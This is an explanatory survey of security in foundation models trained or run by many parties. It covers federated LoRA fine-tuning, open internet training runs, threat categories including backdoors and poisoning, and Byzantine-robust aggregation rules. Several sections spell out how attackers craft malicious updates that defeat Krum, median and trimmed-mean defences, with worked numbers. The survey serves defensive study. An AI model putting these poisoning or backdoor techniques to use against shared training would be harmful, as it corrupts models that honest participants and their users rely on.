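# Security of foundation models trained and run by many parties: poisoning, Byzantine faults, backdoors, inference attacks and intrusion detection

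## How many parties train and run one model, and who can attack it

A foundation model is a large machine-learning model that a developer trains on broad data, such as text from the web, and that other people then adapt to many tasks. Most developers train these models in a datacentre with a single owner, but several parties can now train or run one together. Hospitals can adapt a shared model while each keeps its patients' records on its own computers. Strangers can pool graphics cards (GPUs) over the internet to train a model too big for any one of them to train alone, or run a trained model by splitting it between their machines.

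These parties often have little reason to trust one another. A participant can submit corrupted work that ends up in everyone's model, or try to infer what the others contributed. How well either attack succeeds depends mostly on what each party has to send and what it receives in return, which vary considerably between arrangements.

### Gradients and activations

A language model is a very long formula with billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. It takes in text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for every possible next token. During training, a program runs the model on real text and computes a loss, a single number that is large when the model gave the true next token a low probability. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per parameter. Each entry is the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter went up a little. Training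 moves all the parameters a small step the other way:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient and η for the size of the step.

The formula runs in layers. Each token starts as a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, and each layer turns the vectors from the layer below into new ones, called activations. The forward pass computes the activations from the bottom layer to the top. The backward pass then works down from the loss to compute the gradient. Both gradients and activations depend on the input text, so anyone who holds them has some information about that text.

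### Federated fine-tuning with LoRA

In federated learning, participants called clients keep their data and send only model updates to a server. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Federated Large Language Models* that few clients have the hardware to train a large language model from scratch, so they mostly fine-tune existing models, which means training them further on specialised data.

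The process that Ren, Yu and colleagues (2024) describe in *Advances and Open Challenges in Federated Foundation Models* is a loop. The server sends the current model to the clients. Each client trains it on local data and sends back an update, meaning the change in the parameters. The server combines the updates into a new model, and the loop starts again. The standard way to combine them is FedAvg, a weighted average:

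$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{n_i}{n} \, \Delta_i$$

Here w_t is the model at round t, N is the number of clients, Δ_i is client i's update, n_i is the number of training examples client i has, and n is the total across all clients. If three hospitals hold 100, 100 and 200 records, their updates get weights of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2.

The server cannot check the record counts n_i because the data is private. *Zero-Trust Foundation Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of security for networks of connected devices, identifies this as a weakness. If the first hospital claims 1,000 records instead of 100, its share of the average rises from 25% to 77%. FedAvg also sets no limit on the size of an update, which is why researchers have devised more robust rules such as Krum.

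An update to billions of parameters is a big file to send every round. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) shrinks it. Much of a language model consists of large matrices, and LoRA freezes such a matrix W and learns a small correction to it:

$$W' = W + AB$$

If W has d rows and k columns, A is d by r and B is r by k, with r much smaller than d or k. (Jiang and colleagues write the product as BA, which only swaps the letters.) For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and r = 8, the client trains and sends 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. Together, A and B are an adapter, a small set of trained parameters added to a frozen model. The clients send their adapters to the server, which aggregates them and broadcasts the result.

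Averaging adapters can fail even when every client is honest. Suppose A and B are single numbers whose product is the correction. One client sends A = 1 and B = 1, and another sends A = −1 and B = −1, so both corrections are +1. A server that averages the A's and the B's separately gets 0 for each, and the correction vanishes. The server therefore can't judge an adapter by A or B alone.

A client receives the combined adapter each round and normally doesn't see any other client's contribution. The server's operator sees each client's update separately, unless the clients use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the sum. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) covers a decentralised version with no server, in which devices aggregate models that other devices trained. Each of these devices can therefore see some of what a server would see about its neighbours.

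### Full copies of the model, spread over the internet

Federated learning brings the model to private data. Internet training projects mostly use public data, but they lack enough computing power in one place.

Data parallelism is the simpler way to divide the work of training. Every participant holds a full copy of the model and trains it on a different part of the data. In the naive version, the copies exchange gradients after every step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* estimates that training a 671-billion-parameter model this way would take 5,000 years at internet bandwidth. Working projects communicate far less often and compress what they send.

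Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, shows how. Each participant, or peer, needs at least eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. According to Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, a round begins with identical parameters on all peers. A peer takes 30 training steps on text assigned to it and subtracts its new parameters from the old ones. The result, which they call a pseudo-gradient, is an update with the sign flipped. The peer then keeps only the 64 largest entries out of every 4,096, rounds those to two bits each, and carries most of the remainder over to the next round. This cuts the traffic by a factor of more than 146. Finally all the peers download the same selection of compressed pseudo-gradients and apply their average:

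$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha \, \frac{1}{R} \sum_{r=1}^{R} \widehat{\Delta}_r$$

R is the number of selected peers, the hatted Δ is a compressed pseudo-gradient, and α is a step size. With α = 1 and no compression, this is FedAvg with equal weights.

Each peer uploads its pseudo-gradient to cloud storage at a location the whole network knows. Anyone in the network can therefore inspect another peer's update, or copy it and pretend to have done the work. Little privacy is lost, because the training text is already public.

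A validator running software called Gauntlet makes the selection. It applies some of the contributions to the model and measures whether the loss on small batches of text goes down. A peer whose contribution helps more on random text than on its assigned text gets a negative score, because that pattern suggests copying. Gauntlet also rescales contributions relative to their median size, so that one very large update can't outweigh the rest. These precautions are sensible, but they let whoever runs the validator decide what goes into the model, which makes it a very attractive target.

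### A few layers each

If every peer holds a full copy of the model, the model can't be larger than the smallest permitted peer can hold, as Cruz observes in *Orion-100B*, an account of a rival system from the company Macrocosmos. Cruz puts the cost of a Covenant-class peer at about $50 an hour, so the protocol is permissionless but not everyone can afford to join. Pipeline parallelism avoids the size limit by giving each participant only a few consecutive layers, called a stage. A participant in Macrocosmos's design needs one GPU, at about $1.25 an hour. If such a network let anyone join, an attacker could join for roughly the same price.

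The clearest description of the traffic comes from Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, who trained the 8.6-billion-parameter Pluralis-8B this way. They cut the model into seven stages and put many machines, called workers, on each. A separate program called a trainer holds training text but no parameters, and it moves each piece of text through the model:

- The trainer sends the text to a worker on the first stage and gets activations back. It sends those to a worker on the second stage, and so on up to the last stage, which computes the loss.
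- On the way back down, the trainer returns to the same workers. It gives each one the input that the worker had before, plus the gradient of the loss with respect to the worker's output.
- The worker recomputes its layers, adds to its own store of parameter gradients, and returns the gradient with respect to its input. The trainer passes this to the stage below.
- Every 20 training steps, the workers on a stage average a rotating 5% of their parameters, which stops their copies from drifting apart.

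A worker in a middle stage receives activations and gradients but never the text or the rest of the model. It can alter what it passes on in either direction, and it can send false parameters to the averaging round. That average gives more weight to workers that processed more samples, and each worker's own software keeps the count, which is the same weakness as with FedAvg's n_i. Pluralis Research, which ran the project, used an admission service to verify each newcomer's software. Pluralis let outsiders into the middle stages only, and its own machines did all the averaging, mainly because home connections are unreliable.

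Avraham and colleagues write that no single party ever possesses the full weights. This is true of the contributors but less convincing for Pluralis, which ran the first and last stages and whose machines saved the checkpoints that newcomers to the other stages downloaded.

### Sharing completions instead of gradients

Reinforcement learning usually follows the initial training. The model produces answers, something scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Generating answers takes a lot of computing but very little communication, so it suits machines scattered over the internet.

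A node downloads the current model, takes a prompt such as a maths problem, and has the model write several completions (texts that continue the prompt). A checking program scores the completions, and the node sends out the text and the scores. In some designs, a central group of machines uses these to do all the training. In others, the nodes pool their completions and each node trains its own copy of the model on them. Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-2* applied the general approach to a 32-billion-parameter model and let anyone with suitable hardware contribute.

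The receiving party receives text and scores and computes the gradients itself, so a defence that looks for odd gradients from a particular sender has none to inspect. An attacker can send a completion that earns a good score but contains something unwanted alongside the right answer.

### Running a finished model across several machines

Split inference runs only the forward half of the pipeline. The user's machine, or a coordinator acting for the user, sends the prompt to the holder of the first layers. Activations travel from stage to stage, and the last stage returns probabilities for the next token. The coordinator picks a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

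Inference involves no gradients and leaves the parameters fixed, so a malicious stage can spoil or steer the answers that pass through it, but the damage ends when it leaves. Privacy is the larger worry, because every stage handles activations computed from the user's prompt, which may contain a medical history or a company's source code. Activations computed from public web text reveal little that matters.

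### How large these projects are

| Run | Parameters | Training text | Participants | Each holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion tokens | Up to 14 approved nodes | The full model |
| Psyche Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion tokens | Approved participants only | The full model |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion tokens | At least 70 peers, about 17 per round; open to all | The full model |
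| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion tokens | 330 contributor nodes; open to all | One stage |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion tokens | 48 GPUs in five US datacentres | One stage |

The figures for the first three runs come from Lidin and colleagues, and those for the other runs come from their developers. Prime Intellect developed INTELLECT-1, and Nous Research developed Psyche.

Which of these models is the largest depends on what counts. Orion-100B has the most parameters, but Macrocosmos stopped training it after about two days, as the run was meant to demonstrate that the system works. Covenant-72B is about 700 times bigger than Orion-100B when measured by parameters multiplied by training tokens, a rough measure of the computing used to train a model. The company 0G advertises a training framework that scales to 107 billion parameters, not a finished model that strangers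 trained. Prime Intellect's later INTELLECT-3 has 106 billion parameters, but Sacra's *Prime Intellect* describes training on 512 NVIDIA H200 GPUs, which suggests a cluster rather than many separate contributors.

None of this is near the frontier. Covenant-72B scores 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, a model from 2023. *ImportAI 449* (2026) calls Covenant-72B a standard model that might seem a bit old-fashioned in 2026. For now, then, an attacker gains fairly little by corrupting an open run.

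Comparable numbers are scarcer for federated fine-tuning. An early example in Jiang and colleagues' survey is FedLegal, which fine-tuned all the parameters of RoBERTa-WWM, a small language model by today's standards, on private legal text.

### Who might attack, and why

Most research assumes the attacker is a client or peer that knows the current model, controls its own data, and can send whatever it likes. Li and colleagues also describe attacks in which one adversary injects several fake clients that all work toward the same goal. Open networks make such attacks easier. The 70 peers of Covenant-72B, for example, are 70 identifiers on a blockchain. Lidin and colleagues treat 70 as the minimum number of participants because an identifier can change hands, but the true number could be lower because one owner can register several identifiers.

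The server is in a stronger position because it can read every update that cryptography doesn't hide and can send out a doctored model. Even an operator that follows the protocol threatens privacy if it reads the updates it receives. Validators and trainers have some of the same power. A party that holds one stage of the model has less, but it constantly handles other people's activations.

Some attackers take no part in training or running the model. A supplier can publish a dataset, a base model or an adapter with something hidden in it and wait for people to download it. Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B both trained on collections of web text, so in principle anyone who publishes a web page could supply training data. An outsider may only be able to query the finished model, eavesdrop on the traffic or flood the network. Macrocosmos opened a 15-billion-parameter run to the public in June 2025,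 and Cruz writes that it collapsed almost immediately from a combination of overload and adversarial attacks. Cruz doesn't say how much the attacks contributed.

Most attackers want to degrade the model, steer it toward some chosen behaviour, or read private data. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) sorts attacks by direction, with poisoning going from data to model and extraction of training text going from model back to data. An attack can also combine these aims. Li and colleagues cite one that poisons the shared model so that honest clients' updates reveal more about their data. Other attackers have more commercial motives. *Ten Challenging Problems in Federated Foundation Models* (Fan, Gu and colleagues, 2025) counts model theft among the main threats, and wherever a network pays its contributors, some will want to be paid without doing the work.

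Li and colleagues group the threats to connected devices under five headings, which fit the other arrangements reasonably well. The headings overlap. Poisoning is the usual way to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger such as a particular phrase. A Byzantine participant is one that may send anything, so it could be a deliberate poisoner or somebody with a faulty GPU. The last heading covers intrusion detection systems, which monitor a network's traffic or logs for signs of attack and increasingly use machine learning themselves.

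| Threat | Attacker | Point of entry | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Client, peer, stage holder or data supplier | Training examples, shared completions or updates | A worse model, or wrong answers on chosen inputs |
| Inference attacks | Server, fellow participant, stage holder, or outsider who can query the model | Updates, activations or the model's outputs | Exposure of private text, or of whether a record was in the training data |
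| Byzantine faults | Any participant, malicious or malfunctioning | Updates, activations or reported dataset sizes | Training that stalls, diverges or goes where the attacker wants |
| Backdoors | Client, stage holder, or supplier of data, a base model or an adapter | Poisoned examples and updates, or a downloaded file | Normal behaviour until the trigger appears, then the attacker's choice |
| Attacks on intrusion detection | Outsider or hijacked device; also a client, where several parties train the detector | Traffic altered to look normal, or updates to the detector | Intrusions that raise no alarm |

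## Byzantine faults and robust aggregation

The term Byzantine comes from a puzzle that Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease published in 1982. Several generals surround a city and must agree by messenger whether to attack or retreat. Some of them are traitors, who may tell one colleague to attack and another to retreat. If the messages are unsigned, the loyal generals can be sure of agreeing only if more than two thirds of all the generals are loyal.

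Joint training is easier in one respect, because the participants usually rely on a server to combine their updates and don't have to reach agreement among themselves. The server needs a good estimate of the average honest update, without being told which updates are honest. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) posed the problem in this form, with n participants of whom up to f are Byzantine. Its attackers know the server's rule, see everyone else's updates and can collude. This is pessimistic, but a rule that tolerates such attackers also tolerates a stalled machine or a faulty GPU.

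### Why one liar can break an average

Blanchard and colleagues proved that no linear combination of updates tolerates even one Byzantine participant. Suppose the server computes

$$F = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \Delta_i$$

where Δ_i is participant i's update and the λ_i are non-zero weights. FedAvg has this form. Let U be any vector the attacker would like the server to adopt, and let the attacker be participant n. The attacker sends

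$$\Delta_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\left(U - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \lambda_i \Delta_i\right)$$

Putting this into the first formula cancels every honest update and leaves F = U.

For example, suppose four honest participants send 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0 for some parameter, and a fifth, the attacker, wants the average to be −10. If all five values have equal weight, the attacker must send 5 × (−10) − 4.0 = −54. The mean is then −10, while the median is still 1.0. An attacker who can't see the honest values can't hit −10 exactly, but can still move the mean far from them by sending any huge number.

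### Rules that discount outliers

Blanchard and colleagues showed that two attackers can defeat an obvious repair, which is to pick the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. Suppose five honest participants send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. One attacker sends 100 and the other sends 17.5, the mean of all seven numbers. The mean minimises the sum of squared distances, so the server picks 17.5.

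Their own rule, Krum, avoids this by ignoring distant updates when it computes the score:

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_i} \lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert^2$$

Here N_i is the set of the n − f − 2 updates nearest to Δ_i. The server computes all pairwise distances, calculates each participant's score, and adopts the single update with the lowest score. It breaks ties by choosing the lowest participant number. In the example, each score covers three neighbours. The values 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 tie at 0.06, while 17.5 scores more than 800.

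Krum's guarantee has two conditions. One is that n > 2f + 2, so seven participants can include two attackers but six cannot. The other concerns noise. If the model has d parameters and honest gradients vary around the true gradient g with standard deviation σ in each, then Krum needs

$$\eta(n,f)\,\sqrt{d}\,\sigma < \lVert g \rVert$$

where η is a factor that grows with n and f. For 100 participants and 20 attackers, Blanchard and colleagues' formula gives η ≈ 36, so an honest gradient's typical error must stay below 3% of the true gradient's length. Larger batches of data reduce the noise, but 3% is demanding, and the condition is bound to fail near the end of training, when the gradient shrinks towards zero.

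Krum also throws away every update but one. Multi-Krum averages the m updates with the lowest scores, which usually works better in practice.

*SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) collects the formulas for the main alternatives. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle of the submitted values for each parameter. If more than half the participants are honest, this value lies within the range of the honest ones. The trimmed mean drops the c largest and c smallest values of each parameter and averages the rest, with c at least as large as f. Bulyan uses Krum repeatedly to choose a set of updates, then averages the values closest to the median for each parameter. It needs n ≥ 4f + 3, so at most about a quarter of participants can be Byzantine.

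Several of these rules need an estimate of f, and *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) points out that the true number is usually unknown. Guessing too high discards honest updates, while guessing too low can badly distort the result. If two attackers send −54 alongside the four honest values from the first example, and the server trims only one value from each end, the result is −12.8.

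Clipping takes a different approach and limits everyone's influence without deciding who is lying. Norm clipping shrinks any update longer than a threshold M down to length M, then averages. Centred clipping measures length from a reference point v, normally the previous round's result:

$$v' = v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (\Delta_i - v)\,\min\!\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert \Delta_i - v \rVert}\right)$$

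With v = 1.0 and τ = 0.5, the attacker's −54 counts as 0.5, and the five values from the first example give 0.9. The attackers cannot move the result by more than τf/n in a step. τ is hard to set because a good value depends on how much the honest updates vary.

### Using trusted data or a client's past

A server with some clean data of its own can do better. In FLTrust, the server trains on a small trusted dataset each round to produce a reference update Δ_0. Each client's trust score is the cosine of the angle between its update and the reference, or zero if the cosine is negative. The server rescales every update to the reference's length and averages them in proportion to the scores:

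$$S_i = \max(0, \cos(\Delta_i, \Delta_0)), \qquad F = \frac{1}{\sum_j S_j} \sum_i S_i \, \frac{\lVert \Delta_0 \rVert}{\lVert \Delta_i \rVert}\, \Delta_i$$

An update at 60 degrees to the reference gets half weight, and one that points the opposite way gets none. This method doesn't need an honest majority, but it does need suitable data. Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues (2025) object in *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?* that a server can rarely know how its clients' data are distributed, and that holding samples of it may defeat the purpose of federated learning. The objection is fair for hospitals but weaker for training on public text, where Covenant-72B's validator already tests contributions on data it chooses.

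Other filters compare each client's updates with its earlier ones. FLDetector, which Zaixi Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2022, predicts a client's next update from its last one and an estimate of how the gradient should have changed with the shared model. Clients whose updates repeatedly don't match the predictions get high suspicion scores. The server then groups clients by score and removes the high-scoring group. This method is weaker against consistent attacks. For example, a client that trains properly on corrupted data sends real gradients of the wrong loss, which may be as predictable as honest ones.

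FoolsGold is an earlier filter that Xie, Hu and colleagues (2023) describe in *A Survey on Vulnerability of Federated Learning*. It adds up each client's past updates and compares the totals between clients. Attackers with a common goal tend to send more similar updates than honest clients do, so FoolsGold gives less weight to clients whose totals are similar. It would presumably also penalise honest clients that hold similar data.

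### Lies within the honest range

Most rules that compare updates look for outliers, so an attacker's best response is to send values close to the honest ones. If the honest values are again 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and both attackers send 0.8, the median of the seven falls from 1.0 to 0.9, and so does the trimmed mean with two values dropped from each end. Krum returns 0.8, because the three identical values are at zero distance from one another. The plain average is 0.94, which is closer to the honest average of 1.0 than any of the other three results.

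In *A Little Is Enough*, Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) calculated how far malicious updates can safely deviate from the honest mean. For each parameter, the attackers estimate the honest mean μ and standard deviation σ, from their own data if necessary, and all send μ + zσ. To control the median, they need enough honest participants beyond them to complete a majority. With 24 attackers among 50 participants, a majority is 26, so two honest participants must lie further out. Two is 4% of 50, and about 4% of a normal distribution lies more than 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, so the attackers use z = 1.75.

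Such small shifts can fool Krum, which compares whole updates, because honest updates are far apart when there are many parameters. Suppose a model has a million parameters and each honest value has a standard deviation of 0.001. A typical honest update is then 0.001 × √1,000,000 = 1 away from the mean, and two honest updates are about 1.4 apart. An attacker who shifts every parameter by half a standard deviation is only 0.5 from the mean and about 1.1 from a typical honest update. By Krum's measure, the malicious update is therefore more representative than the honest ones.

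The effect on the loss can be much larger than one would expect from the distance. Honest errors have random signs, so their effects mostly cancel, but an attacker can choose the signs so that the effects add up. If shifting one parameter by 0.001 changes the loss by a millionth, a million such shifts change it by about a thousandth when their directions are random, and raise it by about 1 when they are all in the harmful direction. The attackers can also repeat these shifts every round.

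Baruch and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 20% of participants malicious and a shift of one standard deviation. Without an attack, the model reached 59.6% accuracy. The attack lowered that accuracy by a relative 28% under plain averaging, 45% under the trimmed mean, 52% under Bulyan and 66% under Krum. Averaging lost the least accuracy in this test, but it still collapses if one participant sends −54. Baruch and colleagues note that attackers can have one malicious participant send such a value and use the rest against the robust rules.

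*Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019) treats the choice of malicious update as an optimisation problem. Its attack on Krum estimates which way each parameter is about to move, pushes it the other way, and searches for the largest push at which Krum will still select the malicious update. The paper's attacks substantially raised the error of four supposedly robust methods on four datasets. Two of the attacks, usually called the Krum attack and the Trim attack, later became standard tests.

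Xie, Koyejo and Gupta found another weakness in rules such as Krum and the median, which Zhang and colleagues summarise. These rules guarantee that the aggregate lies within some distance of the mean of the honest updates, but when that mean is small, a vector within that distance can point the opposite way. If it does, training increases the loss even though the guarantee holds.

### How accurate any rule can be

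These attacks all exploit the spread of the honest updates, so it is natural to measure a rule's error against that spread. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, define a rule's robustness coefficient κ* as the largest possible value of

$$\frac{\lVert F - \bar{\Delta}_S \rVert^2}{\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} \lVert \Delta_i - \bar{\Delta}_S \rVert^2}$$

where S is the set of honest participants and Δ̄_S is the mean of their updates. The numerator is the squared error and the denominator is the honest variance. Every rule has κ* ≥ f/(n − 2f), and no rule has a finite κ* unless n > 2f.

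A small example shows where the bound comes from. Suppose two of ten participants are attackers, and the server receives eight 0s and two 1s. If the attackers sent the 1s, the honest participants all sent 0, and a robust rule must return 0. But the attackers might instead have sent two of the 0s. The honest values would then have a mean of 0.25 and a variance of 0.1875, so returning 0 would give a squared error of 0.0625, a third of the variance. This matches the formula, which gives 2/(10 − 4) = 1/3. No robust rule can avoid this error, because the server receives the same numbers in both cases.

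Existing rules do somewhat worse than the bound. With 20 attackers among 100 participants, κ* is between 1.6 and 7.8 for Krum, and between 1.3 and 4.4 for Multi-Krum when it averages the best 80 updates, according to formulas from Bareilles and colleagues. Nine years after Multi-Krum was invented, they were the first to prove that it is robust.

A modest κ* can still allow a large error, because the variance adds up over all the parameters. The known error bound for the coordinate-wise median has a further factor of d, the number of parameters, which would make the bound very large for a model with billions of them. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, suspect that this factor is an artefact of how they measured the variance, since the median often beat Krum in their experiments.

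Participants can reduce random variance by using larger batches, or by sending a running average of recent gradients (momentum) instead of the latest one. Neither method reduces the disagreement that comes from participants having different data.

### When honest participants disagree

Suppose there is no attacker, and an odd number of participants each hold either +1 or −1, in almost equal numbers. The true mean is close to 0, but Krum, the median and the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates) each return +1 or −1, because they are designed to return a typical participant's update and no participant here is typical.

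Karimireddy and colleagues reproduced the problem with MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They made some digits much rarer than others and gave different participants different digits. With no attackers, plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, Krum 89.9% and the median 80.4%. The models trained with Krum and the median had learned only the few most common digits.

In the mimic attack, the attackers choose one honest participant and copy its updates, so that participant's data count several times over. No filter can identify the copies as false, because the original is honest. With five attackers among 25 participants whose data differed, accuracy fell to 37% with Krum, 64% with the median and 79% with the geometric median. Centred clipping maintained 92%, about the same as plain averaging.

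Bucketing, their remedy, randomly sorts the updates into groups of s, averages each group and applies a robust rule to the averages. Under the mimic attack, groups of two raised accuracy from 64% to 79% with the median and from 79% to 91% with the geometric median. The averages resemble one another more than the original updates, but one attacker contaminates a whole group, so the Byzantine share can grow by a factor of s. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) adds that bucketing reduces the disagreement only on average over random groupings, and attackers can do the most damage in rounds with an unfavourable grouping. It proposes mixing each update with its nearest neighbours instead, which gave consistently lower errors in its experiments.

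No such method removes the disagreement entirely. If one hospital's update looks strange, the hospital might be malicious, or it might treat patients that the others never see. Karimireddy and colleagues turned this ambiguity into a theorem. For any training algorithm, there are cases in which the final model satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla L(\theta) \rVert^2 \;\geq\; \Omega(\delta \zeta^2)$$

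where δ is the Byzantine share, ζ² bounds the average squared distance between one honest participant's gradient and the honest mean, and Ω hides a constant factor. A perfectly trained model would have a gradient of zero. More computing doesn't lower the floor, because the strange hospital's updates stay equally ambiguous however long training lasts.

The one possible exception is a model with enough parameters to fit everyone's data at once. All the honest gradients then shrink to zero together, and a persistent attacker stands out. The proof requires disagreement among the honest gradients to be small relative to their average throughout training. With 10% attackers and the aggregation rule's constant taken as 1, the squared disagreement must be less than a sixth of the squared average gradient, so honest participants must agree quite closely from the start. The exception also can't apply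 if honest participants want different answers to the same prompt.

### The case that large models cannot be made safe

*On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (2022) builds on this kind of result to make the much broader argument that most large models are fundamentally vulnerable. It argues that accurate models need huge quantities of data from very different users, some of whom are fake. An honest majority would be enough for secure training if users' data were alike and each user supplied enough of it, but it describes these conditions as unrealistic for most large models.

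The argument that differing data makes some error unavoidable seems mathematically sound to me, but the inference from that error to "cannot be made safe" is weaker.

The floor depends on δζ², so it falls as attackers become rarer or honest data more alike, but the theorem doesn't give its value for any particular language model. The theorem also concerns average performance, which is only loosely related to safety, because a model can have an excellent average loss and still contain a dangerous hidden behaviour.

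The argument also assumes that the server has only the participants' contributions to go on. A server with trusted reference data can resolve some of the ambiguity. In open training runs on public text, a coordinator can assign the text to participants at random, which makes their data similar. Karimireddy and colleagues mention volunteer computing as a setting where the problem of differing data can be solved this way. The remaining differences are between the people who wrote the text, some of whom may be malicious, and robust aggregation does not defend against them.

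The argument is therefore most convincing for federated fine-tuning on private data. Jiang and colleagues believe that differences in data destabilise federated language models more than smaller federated models, because language models are complex and have strong memory. If so, the floor could matter more in federated fine-tuning than the experiments on digits suggest.

### Clients that overstate their data

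Clients can also lie about the record counts that set their weights in FedAvg. *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2021) calls this a weight attack and describes two versions, in which a client with very little data claims a normal amount or a client with a normal amount claims far more. *Federated Learning* (2021), a survey from a signal processing perspective, notes that such a lie corrupts the aggregation rule as well as the client's own contribution.

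Robust rules can make this worse if they use the same weights. Under a weighted median, any client with more than half the weight determines every parameter, so the hospital that inflated its record count in the earlier example would gain complete control.

*Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026) measured the effect of weighting clients by sample size in small medical federations. When a client called Northeast attacked, weighting increased the damage by 2.2 to 7.6 points under every robust rule tested. With the geometric median, the loss grew from 6.9 points to 14.5. Weighting also hurt honest clients. In a heart-disease federation with no attacker, the weighted median reduced the Swiss hospital's influence to zero, and accuracy at the worst-served hospital was 58.8%, compared with 69.8% under the unweighted median. Krum could not be used there because it needs at least five clients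 to tolerate one attacker, and the federation has four hospitals.

The simplest fix is to count clients equally when deciding which updates to discard, then apply the weights to the rest. In another of the study's federations, versions of trimmed mean and Multi-Krum that did this limited the damage to 3.0 and 1.7 points, respectively. However, equal counting gives more influence to anyone who can register several fake clients.

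*A Huber Loss Minimization Approach to Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (2023) uses each client's reported dataset size to limit how far its gradient can deviate. An honest gradient computed on more records should be closer to the true gradient, with an error inversely proportional to the square root of the number of records, so the method tolerates less deviation from clients that report more data. A client that claims 100 times its real dataset size is allowed roughly a tenth of the deviation. The guarantee still holds only if the attackers have a small share of both the clients and the samples.

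### How the older rules rank now

Zhang and colleagues tested 17 defences against 15 attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, for 2,040 combinations. The table gives average accuracy under their model-poisoning attacks. Fang and colleagues ran a separate comparison with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and the table gives the highest error under any of seven attacks in their main MNIST test.

| Rule | Accuracy, MNIST (Zhang) | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 (Zhang) | Worst error, MNIST (Fang) |
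|---|---|---|---|
| FLTrust | 92.0% | 72.0% | – |
| DnC | 83.3% | 69.8% | – |
| Norm clipping | 77.9% | 65.4% | – |
| FLAME | 76.6% | 67.4% | 17% |
| Median | 72.5% | 68.8% | 23% |
| Centred clipping | 66.8% | 61.9% | – |
| Plain average | 62.4% | 57.2% | 90% |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1% | 61.8% | 27% |
| Krum | 58.4% | 60.2% | 90% |
| Bulyan | 56.4% | 63.0% | – |
| Bucketing with Krum | 38.5% | 41.1% | – |
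| FoundationFL with median | – | – | 7% |

DnC finds the direction in which the updates vary most and removes clients whose updates are outliers in that direction. FLAME groups updates by angle, clips them to the median length and adds noise.

Krum, the trimmed mean and Bulyan all did worse than plain averaging on MNIST. Krum's average is a poor guide to how it handles any one attack. In Fang and colleagues' test, its error was 10% or 11% under six attacks and 90% under the Krum attack. The median has performed better than its simplicity would suggest. FLTrust did best, but the test favoured it because its server had clean data from the same distribution as the clients' data. When the clients' data differed, FLTrust was the only defence that averaged about 80% accuracy, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that almost no robust defence exists for that setting.

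The attacks have also varied in effectiveness. Baruch and colleagues' attack reduced average accuracy on MNIST from 95.1% to 57.6%, but on CIFAR-10 only from 71.2% to 70.1%. Zhang and colleagues blame the formula for z, which gave too small a shift. Crude attacks such as random noise and reversed gradients did more damage overall, because many defences failed to stop them.

In Fang and colleagues' own method, FoundationFL, the server finds the client update furthest from the extremes, adds copies of it equal to half the number of clients, and then applies the median or trimmed mean. Errors were at most 12% even when 45% of clients were malicious. Although Fang and colleagues assume that the attacker can't see the added copies, they also assume that the attacker knows the rule and every client's update, which is enough to work out the copies. Their convergence proof also assumes that the server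 generates the extra updates from clean data, which the method doesn't do.

Neither comparison includes a language model. *Watermarking for Byzantine Robust LLM Training* (2026) reports that some of the aggregators with the best theoretical guarantees can't attain them at the scale of a large language model. Computing time is one obstacle. Karimireddy and colleagues note that certain spectral methods take time proportional to d², where d is the number of parameters. For a model with 72 billion parameters, that means about 5 × 10²¹ operations per aggregation. Krum needs much less computation because with 17 peers it calculates only 136 pairwise distances.

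Compression can also make a coordinate-wise median erase most of an update. Covenant-72B's peers, for example, leave most entries of their updates at zero. With 17 peers, the median of an entry is zero unless at least nine of them send a nonzero value for it, so most of what the peers send would be lost unless they largely chose the same entries.

Robust aggregation is easier when participants send adapters instead of full model updates. For the matrix in the earlier LoRA example, sending only the adapter makes the √d in Krum's noise condition 16 times smaller, although splitting the update into A and B gives attackers new ways to avoid detection. *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing* (2026) studies Byzantine participants who fine-tune a shared model with LoRA.

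## Poisoned training examples

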